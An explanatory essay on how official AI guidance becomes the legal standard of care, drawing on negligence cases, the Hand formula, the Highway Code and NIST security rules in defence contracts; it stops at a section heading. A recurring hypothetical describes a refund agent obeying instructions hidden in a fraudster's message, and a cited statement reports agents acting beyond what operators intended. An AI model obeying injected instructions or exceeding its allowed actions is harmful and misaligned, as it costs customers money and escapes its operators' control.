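# How official AI guidance becomes the standard of care for organisations that deploy AI

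## What a standard of care is and who writes guidance for AI deployers

The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable person or organisation in the circumstances. Courts apply it in negligence cases, where someone claims that another party owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard and so caused them harm. Legislation rarely spells out what the standard requires of a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, rather than the developer that built it. Public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom publish voluntary guidance for deployers. But courts, buyers, regulators and legislatures have long measured organisations against official advice, in fields as different as banking and computer security, and ignoring the advice then starts to have consequences. This process can spread a good precaution quickly,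 but it can also entrench the assumptions made in an early document.

Suppose an online retailer with customers in both countries uses an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. This one reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. A fraudster sends it a message with instructions hidden in the text, and the agent pays refunds owed to several hundred customers into the fraudster's account. The retailer could have capped the agent's daily payouts, made staff approve unusual refunds, tested the agent against hostile messages or kept it away from payments altogether. The law does not require the retailer to have taken all of these precautions to count as careful.

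### The four elements of negligence

A claimant suing for negligence in an American or English court has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the retailer owed this customer an obligation to take care. Courts readily find a duty where carelessness could injure people or damage their property. They are much less willing to find one where the customer has lost only money, and a customer with a missing refund may do better to sue on the contract of sale. The retailer might therefore win a negligence case without the court considering how careful it had been, which limits negligence law as a check on agents that handle payments.

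If there was a duty, the claimant must show that the retailer breached it by falling below the standard of care. The test is objective. A court asks what a reasonable firm in the retailer's position would have done, given what it ought to have known at the time, and sincere effort does not excuse missing what others would have seen. Official guidance matters mostly at this stage, because published warnings and precautions make it hard for a careless firm to argue that nobody could have foreseen the fraud or that nothing could have been done about it.

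Causation links the breach to the loss. If the retailer carelessly had no human approval step, but any human approver would have approved these refunds, the missing step did not cause the loss. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that people harmed by an AI system often struggle to prove its part in the harm, or even to notice it, and so may never sue. Finally, damage means a loss that the law recognises, so nobody has a claim if the agent almost paid the fraudster but did not.

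### The Hand formula

The best-known way of deciding whether a missing precaution amounts to a breach comes from an American case about a barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York had to decide whether a barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended in a busy harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Hand named three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss if the harm occurs (L). A precaution is due when

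B < P × L

English judges weigh much the same factors without using a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held a cricket club not liable after a ball struck a woman on the road outside, largely because balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years.

As an illustration, suppose 10,000 of the retailer's refunds each year go to an account other than the one the customer paid from. A staff member could check each of these for $4, so B is $40,000 a year. If the fraud succeeds, customers lose $500,000 (L) before anyone notices. Reasonable care requires the checks if the yearly chance of the fraud (P) is above 8%, because P × L is then greater than B. At 10%, P × L is $50,000 and the checks are required, but at 5% it is $25,000 and they are not.

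That assumes the check always works. If staff catch only three frauds in four, the check saves three quarters of the expected loss, and that saving is the figure to compare with B. Another precaution, a software cap on daily payouts, might cost $5,000 a year and limit the loss to $100,000.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss avoided if P is 10% | Due when P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check that never fails | $40,000 | $50,000 | 8% |
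| Human check that catches three frauds in four | $40,000 | $37,500 | 10.7% |
| Daily cap on payouts | $5,000 | $40,000 | 1.25% |
| The same imperfect human check, with the cap already in place | $40,000 | $7,500 | 53% |

The cap is clearly justified on almost any estimate. The human check is harder to justify, and once the cap is in place it looks like a waste of money. Guidance requiring every deployer to put a human in the loop would therefore go beyond what the formula requires of this retailer.

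The retailer, or a court, could only partly estimate these three quantities. The cost of staff time is easy to find, but the annoyance that slower refunds cause honest customers is harder to measure. The size of the loss depends on how long the fraud runs before someone spots it. The probability is the hardest to estimate, because the retailer has nothing like the thirty-year record of cricket balls to count from. Fraudsters also choose their targets partly by looking for weak defences, so the chance of an attack depends on what the retailer and its competitors do.

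The systems also change too quickly for a track record to build up. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK minister for AI, describes several incidents over the summer in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. It also cites government tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A failure rate measured on last year's agent is therefore weak evidence about this year's, yet the retailer's whole case could depend on whether P was 5% or 11%.

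Hand recognised the problem. His *Carroll Towing* opinion contains no figures, and in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he called attempts to solve such an equation "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor decides a case. American juries seldom hear the formula. Judges tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors who know nothing about AI agents need outside guidance to answer that question.

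One guide to the standard of care is what other firms do, but a new field has few established practices, and common practice has never been conclusive. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although going without one was common practice. A radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues argue from this case that voluntary AI standards, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force in American negligence law.

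The tugboat case establishes only the narrower point that an industry cannot lower the standard of care by being collectively lax. It does not settle whether a court will instead use a government framework as the standard. By the same reasoning, a firm could follow a framework fully and still be negligent if it skipped a cheap and obvious precaution that the framework left out.

### NIST, the AI Security Institute and the ICO

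The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce that publishes technical standards and frameworks. It can neither order the retailer to adopt them nor fine the retailer for ignoring them.

NIST's AI centre tests models and writes guidelines. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described it as a place to go to have a model checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's campaign to have everyone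 call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Deployers will find "SI" in recent documents and "AI" in older ones, but both terms mean the same technology.

The centre's job has changed less than its name. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists guidelines and best practices, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It lists no enforcement powers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to put the centre into law, which means that at that point it had no statute of its own. The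 bill would give the centre a fourth name and authorise $20 million a year, a sum its sponsor called "insufficient". Congress appropriated at most $10 million for fiscal 2026.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now part of the Cabinet Office. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), says that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations do not designate any system as safe, and that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute also cannot require developers to let it see their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The paper reports that in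 September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that 17 days passed before access resumed.

The government may still add to the law around the institute. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), the Cabinet Office promised to explore stronger legal protections and ways of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, but it had not yet settled the details.

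Neither evaluator can tell the retailer much about its refund agent, because they test developers' models, often for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The retailer's problem is how it connected a model to its payment system, which even a reassuring evaluation of the model would not have covered. But the general advice these bodies publish could help the retailer, or be held against it later.

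The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is the only body described here that can issue fines. On 30 September 2026 a new Information Commission, still commonly known as the ICO, took over its functions. The Commission has a board instead of a single commissioner but, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), has the same powers.

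According to the UK government's *ICO and Redress*, the regulator can order an organisation to take specified steps, prosecute certain offences and levy fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine an organisation that fails to comply with its formal demands for information, according to the ICO's *Data Protection Fining Guidance*. These powers apply only where personal data is involved. They cover a refund agent that handles names, addresses and bank details, but an agent that only reorders warehouse stock might never come to the regulator's attention. The regulator cannot award compensation, so a customer who wants it has to go to court.

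Even a regulator such as the ICO cannot fine anyone merely for ignoring its advice. *About this guidance*, which introduces the ICO's advice on AI, says this advice is "not a statutory code". A statutory code is a code of practice that legislation requires a regulator to write and that courts must take into account. When the ICO launched the advice in 2020, WiredGov's *ICO launches new AI and data protection guidance* explained that "must" marks what the law requires and "should" marks good practice. An organisation may skip the good practice without penalty if it meets the law some other way.

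### Four routes by which guidance hardens

Most of this advice, then, comes from bodies that cannot punish anyone. Other people supply the consequences, and they do it by four routes.

The most direct way for guidance to influence the standard of care is as evidence in court. For example, the lawyer for a customer suing a retailer may call an expert, who produces the guidance and testifies that a careful retailer would have followed it. The court can disagree, so the guidance's weight depends on how persuasive the judge or jury finds it.

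A buyer can write the guidance into a contract. If the retailer's software supplier has promised to follow a NIST document and does not, the retailer can sue for breach of that promise without proving negligence, and it may be able to end the contract. Governments are large buyers, so they can press suppliers to accept such terms without any new law. NIST reports an agreement for CAISI to support AI evaluation in procurement by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body to certify the firms that meet them.

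When a legal duty is vague, a regulator's guidance can become the standard of care. UK data protection law requires security measures "appropriate" to the risk, taking into account the cost of the measures and the likelihood and severity of harm, which are close to Hand's three quantities. Someone has to decide what "appropriate" means for an AI agent that pays refunds. If the regulator publishes its interpretation and later investigates a firm, the firm can argue for a different one, but the regulator decides whether to fine it.

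A legislature can also name the document in a statute. It may make compliance an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, even if the violation occurred. Or it may create a rebuttable presumption, which requires a court to find that a firm that followed the document took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. Both options reward firms for adopting the guidance and make it harder for an injured person to win. When NTIA asked for views on AI accountability, few respondents discussed this kind of legal protection, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have it. The drafters must also decide which version of the document counts. If they name the current edition, the law keeps rewarding firms for following it even after its authors have changed their minds. If they name the latest edition at any given time, an agency with no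 power to regulate can change firms' legal position by publishing a revision.

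## Playground safety guidelines in a negligence trial

American courts had to decide how to treat voluntary safety advice long before anyone deployed AI agents. One of the clearest cases is *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, which is about monkey bars at a South Carolina school. The South Carolina Court of Appeals ruled on it in 2000, and the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled in 2002 after the school district appealed.

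### The accident and the trial

The bars originally had a bench underneath, and children lay on it and pulled themselves along by their hands. In 1991 the principal of Irmo Elementary School noticed children climbing on top of the bars instead. To make the playground safer, he brought in a playground equipment sales representative, who had no engineering training. The representative removed the bench and lowered the bars to between 20 and 30 inches off the ground, so that children now walked across the top. He added no handrails or non-slip surface.

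On 9 December 1994, after light rain, nine-year-old Ginger Sierra slipped on one of the bars. Her right leg caught between the bars and her thighbone broke, damaging the growth plate, the tissue that lets a child's bone lengthen. Surgeons later removed the growth plates in both legs so that her legs would not grow unevenly. Her doctor testified that she would be shorter as a result.

Her mother, Christine Elledge, sued the school district for negligence. Her lawyers wanted the jury to hear about playground safety guidelines that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, had first published in 1981, and a playground equipment standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a private standards body. The trial judge excluded both because they were not "binding" on the district and the district had not "adopted" them. In June 1998 the jury found for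 the district.

The lawyers had put the excluded testimony on the record so that an appeal court could read it. Steven Bernheim, their playground safety expert, would have told the jury that the altered bars fell short of the guidelines because they had no handrails or grit on the walking surface. He accepted that the documents were only guidelines but said the industry "stands by" them. Joe Tommie, the district's own purchasing coordinator, had said that the district required new equipment to meet both documents: "That's normally the standard we use to ensure that we purchase safe equipment."

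### What the appeal courts decided

The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that order by four votes to one. Both courts thought the trial judge was wrong to ask whether the district had adopted the guidelines. The family did not need to prove that, because they were offering the guidelines only as evidence of what a careful school would do.

The district also argued that nobody had shown that schools applied the guidelines to equipment they already owned. The Supreme Court called this "simply untenable". The district used the guidelines to buy safe equipment, and keeping old equipment safe was part of the same job. The district had not applied them to old equipment in 1994, but that did not mean "that it should not have". Its purchasing policy had therefore become evidence against it. The same thing could happen to the online retailer with the refund agent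 if it made its software supplier follow a NIST document and then ignored that document when it connected the agent to its payment system.

The district relied on *Kiehner v. School District of Philadelphia*, a 1998 Pennsylvania case in which the court kept a building code from the jury. But Philadelphia had adopted that code on the express condition that owners of existing buildings need not comply, and the school was older than the code. The district could point to no such exemption for old equipment in the CPSC guidelines.

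Justice Moore, who dissented, thought the family had not proved that the guidelines covered existing equipment. He had a point. Bernheim had said that the district should have had policies for bringing old equipment up to the guidelines, but he never said explicitly that they applied to it, and he once told the district's lawyer, "I don't want to discuss retrofitting." The majority inferred that they did from the rest of his testimony. Moore also thought the exclusion had done no harm, since the jury had heard Bernheim say that the bars failed industry standards and Tommie describe the purchasing policy.

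The majority's answer to this second objection explains much of why official guidance helps a claimant. An expert's opinion that the bars were unsafe is one paid witness's view, and the other side can hire a witness who disagrees. The majority called the guidelines an "objective standard" that would have "greatly enhanced" the experts' testimony. A federal agency with no stake in the lawsuit had written them before Ginger fell.

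The family won the right to show the guidelines to a new jury. Neither court found the district negligent, and the new jury could still have decided that the district had taken reasonable care.

### How a guideline becomes evidence

The first test is relevance, and it is easy to meet. Under South Carolina's rules, evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. A recommendation can therefore be relevant even if it isn't binding.

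A witness then has to connect the document to the accident, which lawyers call laying a foundation. The Supreme Court was satisfied because Bernheim would have testified that the guidelines were in effect when Ginger fell, that they applied to any group offering playground equipment for public use, and that her injury was the kind they were meant to prevent. He would also have testified that schools received copies through meetings of principals and superintendents. Evidence that the defendant received the guidelines helps a claimant but may not be essential, because the Supreme Court cited *Walheim v. Kirkpatrick*, a 1982 Pennsylvania case in which the court held trampoline safety standards admissible although the defendants had not known about them.

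Laying the foundation could be the hard part for the retailer's customers. Their expert would need a document that was current on the day of the fraud and applied to firms deploying agents. Advice to developers on testing a model for dangerous chemistry knowledge would not qualify.

Once the jury has the document, it decides how much weight to give it. Both courts quoted *McComish v. DeSoi*, a 1964 New Jersey case in which the court described a safety code as "illustrative evidence" of the practices generally prevailing in an industry. The code is used to support the expert's opinion about the standard of care. The defendant can argue that the code is out of date, that it was written for a different sort of equipment or that the precaution costs too much for what it achieves. The Court of Appeals cited *Sawyer v. Dreis & Krump*, in which New York's highest court held in 1986 that a trial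 judge should have told the jury that such standards were not conclusive.

A document can be admitted as evidence even if it fits the facts only loosely, as *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises, Ltd* (2012), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, shows. Bonnie Cook, a passenger on the cruise ship *Oasis of the Seas*, tripped over a change in floor level near a café and broke her hip. She wanted to rely on five sets of guidelines, and Royal Caribbean asked the judge to exclude all of them because none had the force of law. The judge held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care", and admitted four of the five.

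| Document | Royal Caribbean's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM practice for safe walking surfaces | Written for walkways on land | Admitted |
| International Maritime Organization circular on access for elderly and disabled passengers | Written for ferries | Admitted |
| Accessibility guidelines for passenger vessels | Only a draft, and about disabled passengers | Admitted |
| Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association | About escape from fire and other hazards | Admitted |
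| Recommended practice for marine lighting | Cook did not blame the lighting | Excluded |

The judge stressed that he had not yet decided to give any of the four documents weight. Royal Caribbean could challenge them at trial, where he, not a jury, would decide the facts. The ruling is therefore less bold than it looks, because a judge sitting alone can admit a weak document and then disregard it.

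The judge thought the draft might show both what reasonable care required and that Royal Caribbean had notice of the danger. Agencies often publish drafts of AI guidance for comment, and on this reasoning a claimant could use one before the agency finalises the text.

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* (2026), a review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, cites *Elledge* and *Cook* and concludes that courts already use AI frameworks such as NIST's to define the standard of care. Part of this argument is sound, since the same rules of evidence would apply to an AI framework. But the two cases concern a playground and a cruise ship, so they don't show that courts are already doing this with AI, and Fryc cites no decision in which a court measured a firm's care against NIST's framework.

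### Negligence per se

The trial judge's questions about binding force and adoption belong to a different doctrine, negligence per se, under which a court treats the breach of a statute as a breach of the duty of care. If South Carolina had passed a law requiring handrails on any raised playground walkway, the family could have proved that the bars had none. In a state that applies the doctrine in full, that proof would have established breach without any argument about what a reasonable school would do. The family would still have had to prove that the missing handrails caused the injury. Courts also generally require that the law was intended to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm.

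Under this doctrine, the legislature has already decided that handrails are worth their cost, so the jury does not consider the question. A guideline leaves that decision to the jury. The school may argue that handrails would have tempted children to climb higher, and the jury may believe it.

Courts have good reason to keep the two doctrines apart. If they treated every departure from official advice as negligence per se, an agency with no power to regulate would in effect be making law without the votes or formal procedures that laws and regulations normally go through.

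### Common practice and the tugboats

The district argued that other schools did not apply the guidelines to old equipment, which was an appeal to common practice. American courts have distrusted such appeals since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit tugboat case with an opinion by Learned Hand. Kierans and colleagues apply the case to AI.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast predicted worse weather. Neither tug's master heard it, because the only radio receivers on board were the masters' private sets and neither worked.

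Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radio receivers. Judge Hand held that the owner of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* should have done the same. He rejected common practice as an excuse because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

That statement went further than the case needed. Kierans and colleagues describe going without a receiver as common practice, but Hand found "no custom at all", since some tugs had receivers and some did not. He reasoned that where some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. A claimant suing over an AI agent might therefore need to show only that a few competitors had capped their agents' payouts, not that most of the industry had.

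A federal statute dealt with ships' radios, but Hand thought it irrelevant because it required transmitters, so that ships could call for help, and these tugs had needed receivers to get weather reports. The owner could not do without receivers just because Congress had not required them.

### Why following guidance protects less than ignoring it harms

Suppose official guidance recommends that staff approve unusual refunds, and the retailer skips this step. After the fraud, the retailer has to explain that choice to jurors who already know the outcome. If it had followed the guidance, it could use the guidance to show only that it took one precaution, and the customer's lawyer could still argue that it should have taken another, such as a daily payout cap.

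This asymmetry comes from what the evidence can prove, not from a rule of law. Compliance can help a defendant win. The judge in *Cook* cited *Alderman v. Wysong & Miles*, a 1986 Florida case in which the trial court admitted standards from a private, voluntary body, the defendant won, and the appeal court upheld the result. A firm can also defend a departure if it can show that the recommended step made no sense for its business. But departing is riskier than complying, so a cautious firm may pay for a human check that does almost nothing once a cap is in place.

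The courts in *Elledge* held only that a jury could hear about the guidelines, but advice to South Carolina's playground owners moved towards treating them as requirements. The Municipal Association of South Carolina's *Meeting Playground Safety Standards* tells towns about the ruling, notes that no federal standard is mandatory and points them to the CPSC's handbook. Church Law & Tax's *Personal Injuries on Church Property and During Church Activities* goes further and tells churches to make sure their equipment complies with the CPSC and ASTM standards. A church treasurer would reasonably take those standards for requirements. The school district had been using the guidelines to inspect and maintain its playgrounds since before the appeal courts ruled, starting in July 1997, the month before Elledge sued.

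Complying with a safety standard protects a firm least when the firm knows that compliance is not enough. *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler Corporation*, decided by the Tennessee Supreme Court in 2008, concerned a Dodge minivan that a speeding pickup truck hit from behind. The front passenger's seat collapsed backwards, and the passenger's head struck eight-month-old Joshua Flax in the seat behind. He died the next day. The minivan's seats were stronger than the federal safety standard required and similar to those of other manufacturers. Under a Tennessee statute, meeting the federal standard gave DaimlerChrysler a rebuttable presumption that the seats were not unreasonably dangerous.

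The jury nevertheless awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation. The trial judge cut the punitive award for Joshua's death from $65.5 million to $13,367,345. An intermediate court struck out the reduced award, but the Supreme Court restored it by a vote that Claims Journal (2008) reported as 3–2. The majority accepted that compliance was evidence that the company had not been reckless, but held that it was "not dispositive". They relied on testimony that the company's minivan safety team had judged the seats inadequate in 1993, that managers had ordered the minutes of that meeting destroyed, and that the team's chairman lost his job after threatening to go to regulators. Even the company's two experts on seat design agreed that meeting the federal standard was not enough to protect passengers.

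DaimlerChrysler argued that seats which give way in a crash absorb its force and protect the people in them. Justice Koch, who dissented in part, saw a genuine debate among engineers. Overlawyered's *SCOTUS refuses to review Flax punitive damages* (2009) likewise called it a good-faith dispute and said the company got "no credit" for exceeding the federal standard. This criticism is not quite fair to the Tennessee court, which did count compliance in the company's favour. The jury could have accepted that engineers disagreed and still punished the company for hiding its own safety team's conclusions.

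Fryc finds that courts generally treat compliance as a sign of good faith but lists two exceptions besides *Flax*. In both, the manufacturer had met industry standards, but the one in *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994) had resisted safer designs because of their cost, and the one in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995) had knowingly endangered people. The federal seat standard in *Flax* was binding law, so a firm that followed voluntary guidance is unlikely to get more protection. A retailer could follow every NIST recommendation and still be held liable if its engineers had warned that the refund agent obeyed instructions hidden in customers' messages and nobody had acted.

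### The Highway Code

The Highway Code, which sets out rules for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, is a well-known example in English law of official advice with a statute behind it. *The Official Highway Code* (2019) uses "must" for rules that restate the law, and breaking one of these is an offence. The other rules are advice, often worded with "should". The ICO's AI guidance uses the same convention, but Parliament has spelled out the legal consequences of the Highway Code's advice.

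Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to observe the Code does not in itself make anyone liable to prosecution, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure as tending to establish or disprove liability. So a claimant does not need an expert like Bernheim to lay a foundation for using the Code.

The statute leaves the Code's weight to the court. In *Powell v Phillips*, a 1972 case about a pedestrian who was in the road instead of on the pavement, the Court of Appeal held that a breach of the Code creates no presumption of negligence and is one circumstance among others. In practice, judges often consider it first. *Road traffic accidents*, a LexisNexis guide for lawyers, describes the Code as the court's starting point for assessing a driver's care.

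Defendants can also cite the Code against victims. The Court of Appeal case *Lac & Ors v Clayton* (2009) arose from a diesel spill on a London flyover. Three men had stopped after losing control of their car and were standing beside it when another driver skidded into it, killing one and injuring the others. The second driver admitted causing the accident but argued that the men were partly to blame, because the Code advises people to move to a safe place after a crash. One of the rules he cited applied only to motorways, and the flyover was not one.

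Lady Justice Smith thought the Code was still somewhat relevant, since a court can use common sense to adapt the Code's advice to similar situations. But the Code set no "higher or different standard" from ordinary care. The men had been out of the car for a minute or two, they were shaken, and it was not obvious where on the flyover they would be safer. The court held that they had not been negligent.

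This is close to the American treatment of guidelines as evidence, but section 38(7) covers only the Highway Code. Someone who wanted to use the AI Security Institute's advice in an English court would have to persuade the judge that it was relevant, as with any other evidence. Parliament also keeps some control over what goes into the Code. Before making a substantive change, the minister must consult representative organisations and lay the proposal before both Houses for 40 days, and either House can block it. The South Carolina courts required no such procedure before a jury could hear about the playground guidelines, and in *Cook* the judge admitted an unfinished document.

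## NIST security controls in US defence contracts

A jury can decide that official advice wasn't worth following, but a buyer can remove that choice by making the advice a contract term. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, did this with a set of NIST computer security requirements. If a contractor knowingly bills the department without having met the requirements, the Justice Department can now pursue the contractor for fraud.

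### From recommendation to contract clause

NIST published Special Publication 800-171 in 2015. It covers "controlled unclassified information" that contractors keep on their own computers. This is government information that needs protection but is not classified, such as the technical drawings for a military part. Revision 2, the version discussed here, has 110 requirements. They range from simple ones, such as escorting visitors or limiting failed login attempts, to ones that may need specialist staff, such as monitoring the network for attacks. NIST wrote the list as recommendations to federal agencies and had no power to impose it on their suppliers.

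The Department of Defense did have that power, because it decides which companies to pay. A standard contract clause in its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), requires contractors to provide "adequate security" for sensitive defence information. The clause, 252.204-7012, defines the minimum as implementing SP 800-171, which contractors had until the end of 2017 to do. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the department relies on about 200,000 companies, though not all of them handle this kind of information.

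"Adequate" is about as vague as "reasonable", but the clause leaves much less to argue about. A contractor can ask the department to accept an equally effective alternative to a requirement, but it can't skip the requirement on the grounds that the precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent, as Learned Hand's formula might allow. The British government requires some suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which is less demanding because it covers a short list of basic controls.

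The clause originally referred to the edition of SP 800-171 in effect when the department invited bids. In May 2024, days before NIST published Revision 3, the department ordered contractors to keep using Revision 2, which spared them from redoing their work at once. But the DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, issued in July 2026, still specifies Revision 2, so contractors are following a version that NIST replaced more than two years earlier.

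### How contractors score themselves

For the first few years the department mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. A rule that took effect in November 2020 added two clauses, 252.204-7019 and 252.204-7020, that required contractors to score their own compliance and post the result in a government database. The clauses also allowed government assessors to check compliance.

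Under the department's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not implemented. The size of the deduction depends on how much damage the gap could do.

| Requirements | Example | Points lost for each gap | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Limiting access to authorised users | 5 | 210 |
| 2 | Multi-factor login; approved encryption | 5, or 3 if partly in place | 10 |
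| 14 | Screening staff before giving them access | 3 | 42 |
| 51 | Escorting visitors | 1 | 51 |
| 1 | A written security plan | No score is possible without it | None |

The department set the perfect score at 110 to match the number of requirements. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is -203. A score of 60 does not mean that a firm has met 60 requirements, because some deductions are larger than one point. A contractor that met 88 requirements would score zero if the 22 it missed were worth five points each.

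The method gives no credit for partial work, except on the two requirements for login and encryption. A firm that restricts access on nine of its ten servers loses the same five points as one that restricts it on none. The score is therefore a rough measure of security, and a firm that has nearly met a requirement has an incentive to report it as met.

### How an invoice becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Each false claim also carries a penalty. *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, a guide from the security software company Kiteworks, puts it at $14,308 to $28,619. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

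The claim is usually an invoice. An invoice can be false because it bills for work the contractor never did, or because of what the contractor leaves out. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bill describing specific services can be a misleading half-truth if the supplier hides that it broke an important requirement in providing them. A defence contractor that does all the work it bills for may therefore still submit a false claim if it does the work on computers that lack the promised security.

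The government must also prove that the contractor acted knowingly. *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk Despite CMMC Phase II*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, explains that this includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. An honest mistake about a difficult requirement is not fraud, but a manager who posts a perfect score without checking anything would have trouble using that defence.

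Finally, the breach must be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. The court said in *Escobar* that if the government knows about a breach and still pays the claim in full, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material.

A negligence claimant has to prove damage, but the government can bring a False Claims Act case without showing that anyone broke into the contractor's computers. It also doesn't have to show that a careful firm would have met the requirement, because the contractor promised to meet it and accepted payment.

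### The LOGZONE settlement

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, won two Navy contracts for work at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, in March 2021 and November 2022. Both contained clause 7012 and the two scoring clauses, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company. On 13 October 2021 LOGZONE reported a perfect score of 110. On 2 February 2024 government assessors completed their own review and gave the company a score of -170.

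A score of -170 means losing 280 of the 313 points available. LOGZONE therefore met at most 33 of the 109 requirements that carry points and fell short on at least 76. Some of the gaps were serious. The agreement refers to missing controls that could "lead to significant exploitation of the system", which is close to how the scoring method describes a five-point requirement.

The 280-point gap between the two scores is hard to explain by a decline in security or by poor records, though either could have contributed. The scores were more than two years apart, and a company's security can get worse in that time. Poor records could have cost LOGZONE some points because the assessors carried out what the department calls a medium assessment, which consists mainly of reading documents and questioning the contractor. The government alleged that the company had been billing the Navy since May 2021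 while knowing that it did not comply.

LOGZONE did not post its score until October, so the score cannot have made the earlier invoices false. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny*, another law firm's account, divides the government's theory into two parts, the inflated score and the invoices LOGZONE sent while knowing it had not implemented every control. The agreement bases the false claims on the second part. The perfect score made the case much worse for the company, but the government could have alleged fraud without it.

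The invoices in the case run until 8 March 2025, 13 months after the government's assessors gave LOGZONE a score of -170. If the Navy knew the score and kept paying, LOGZONE could have cited *Escobar* to argue that the missing controls were not material. The government might have replied that the officials who approved the invoices had not seen the assessment. No court considered either argument, because LOGZONE settled. The Department of Justice's press release of 18 June 2026, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, states that the claims "are allegations only".

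The Navy had paid LOGZONE $682,193.37 under the two contracts. The company agreed to pay $507,144 plus interest, and $253,572 of that was restitution. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that doubling the restitution is typical of these settlements. The agreement does not show how the restitution, about 37% of what the Navy had paid, was calculated. It contains no allegation that LOGZONE neglected the logistics work or lost any data. Under the agreement, the government can still prosecute the company or bar it from future contracts.

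MORSECORP had a gap similar to LOGZONE's. It had reported a score of 104 when a consultant put it at -142, and Baker Donelson lists a $4.6 million settlement with the company. The government chose which cases to pursue, so these two are weak evidence about the typical contractor. Other evidence suggests a wider problem, however. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

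Contractors also have an incentive to overstate their scores, because a low score can lose a firm a contract and a false one may go unnoticed for years. According to Foley's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, the LOGZONE case came from a government audit and involved no whistleblower. Baker Donelson counts nine cybersecurity fraud settlements across the whole federal government in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million in total. Enforcement is growing, but a contractor with a false score is still fairly unlikely to end up in such a settlement.

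### Third-party certification and its suspension

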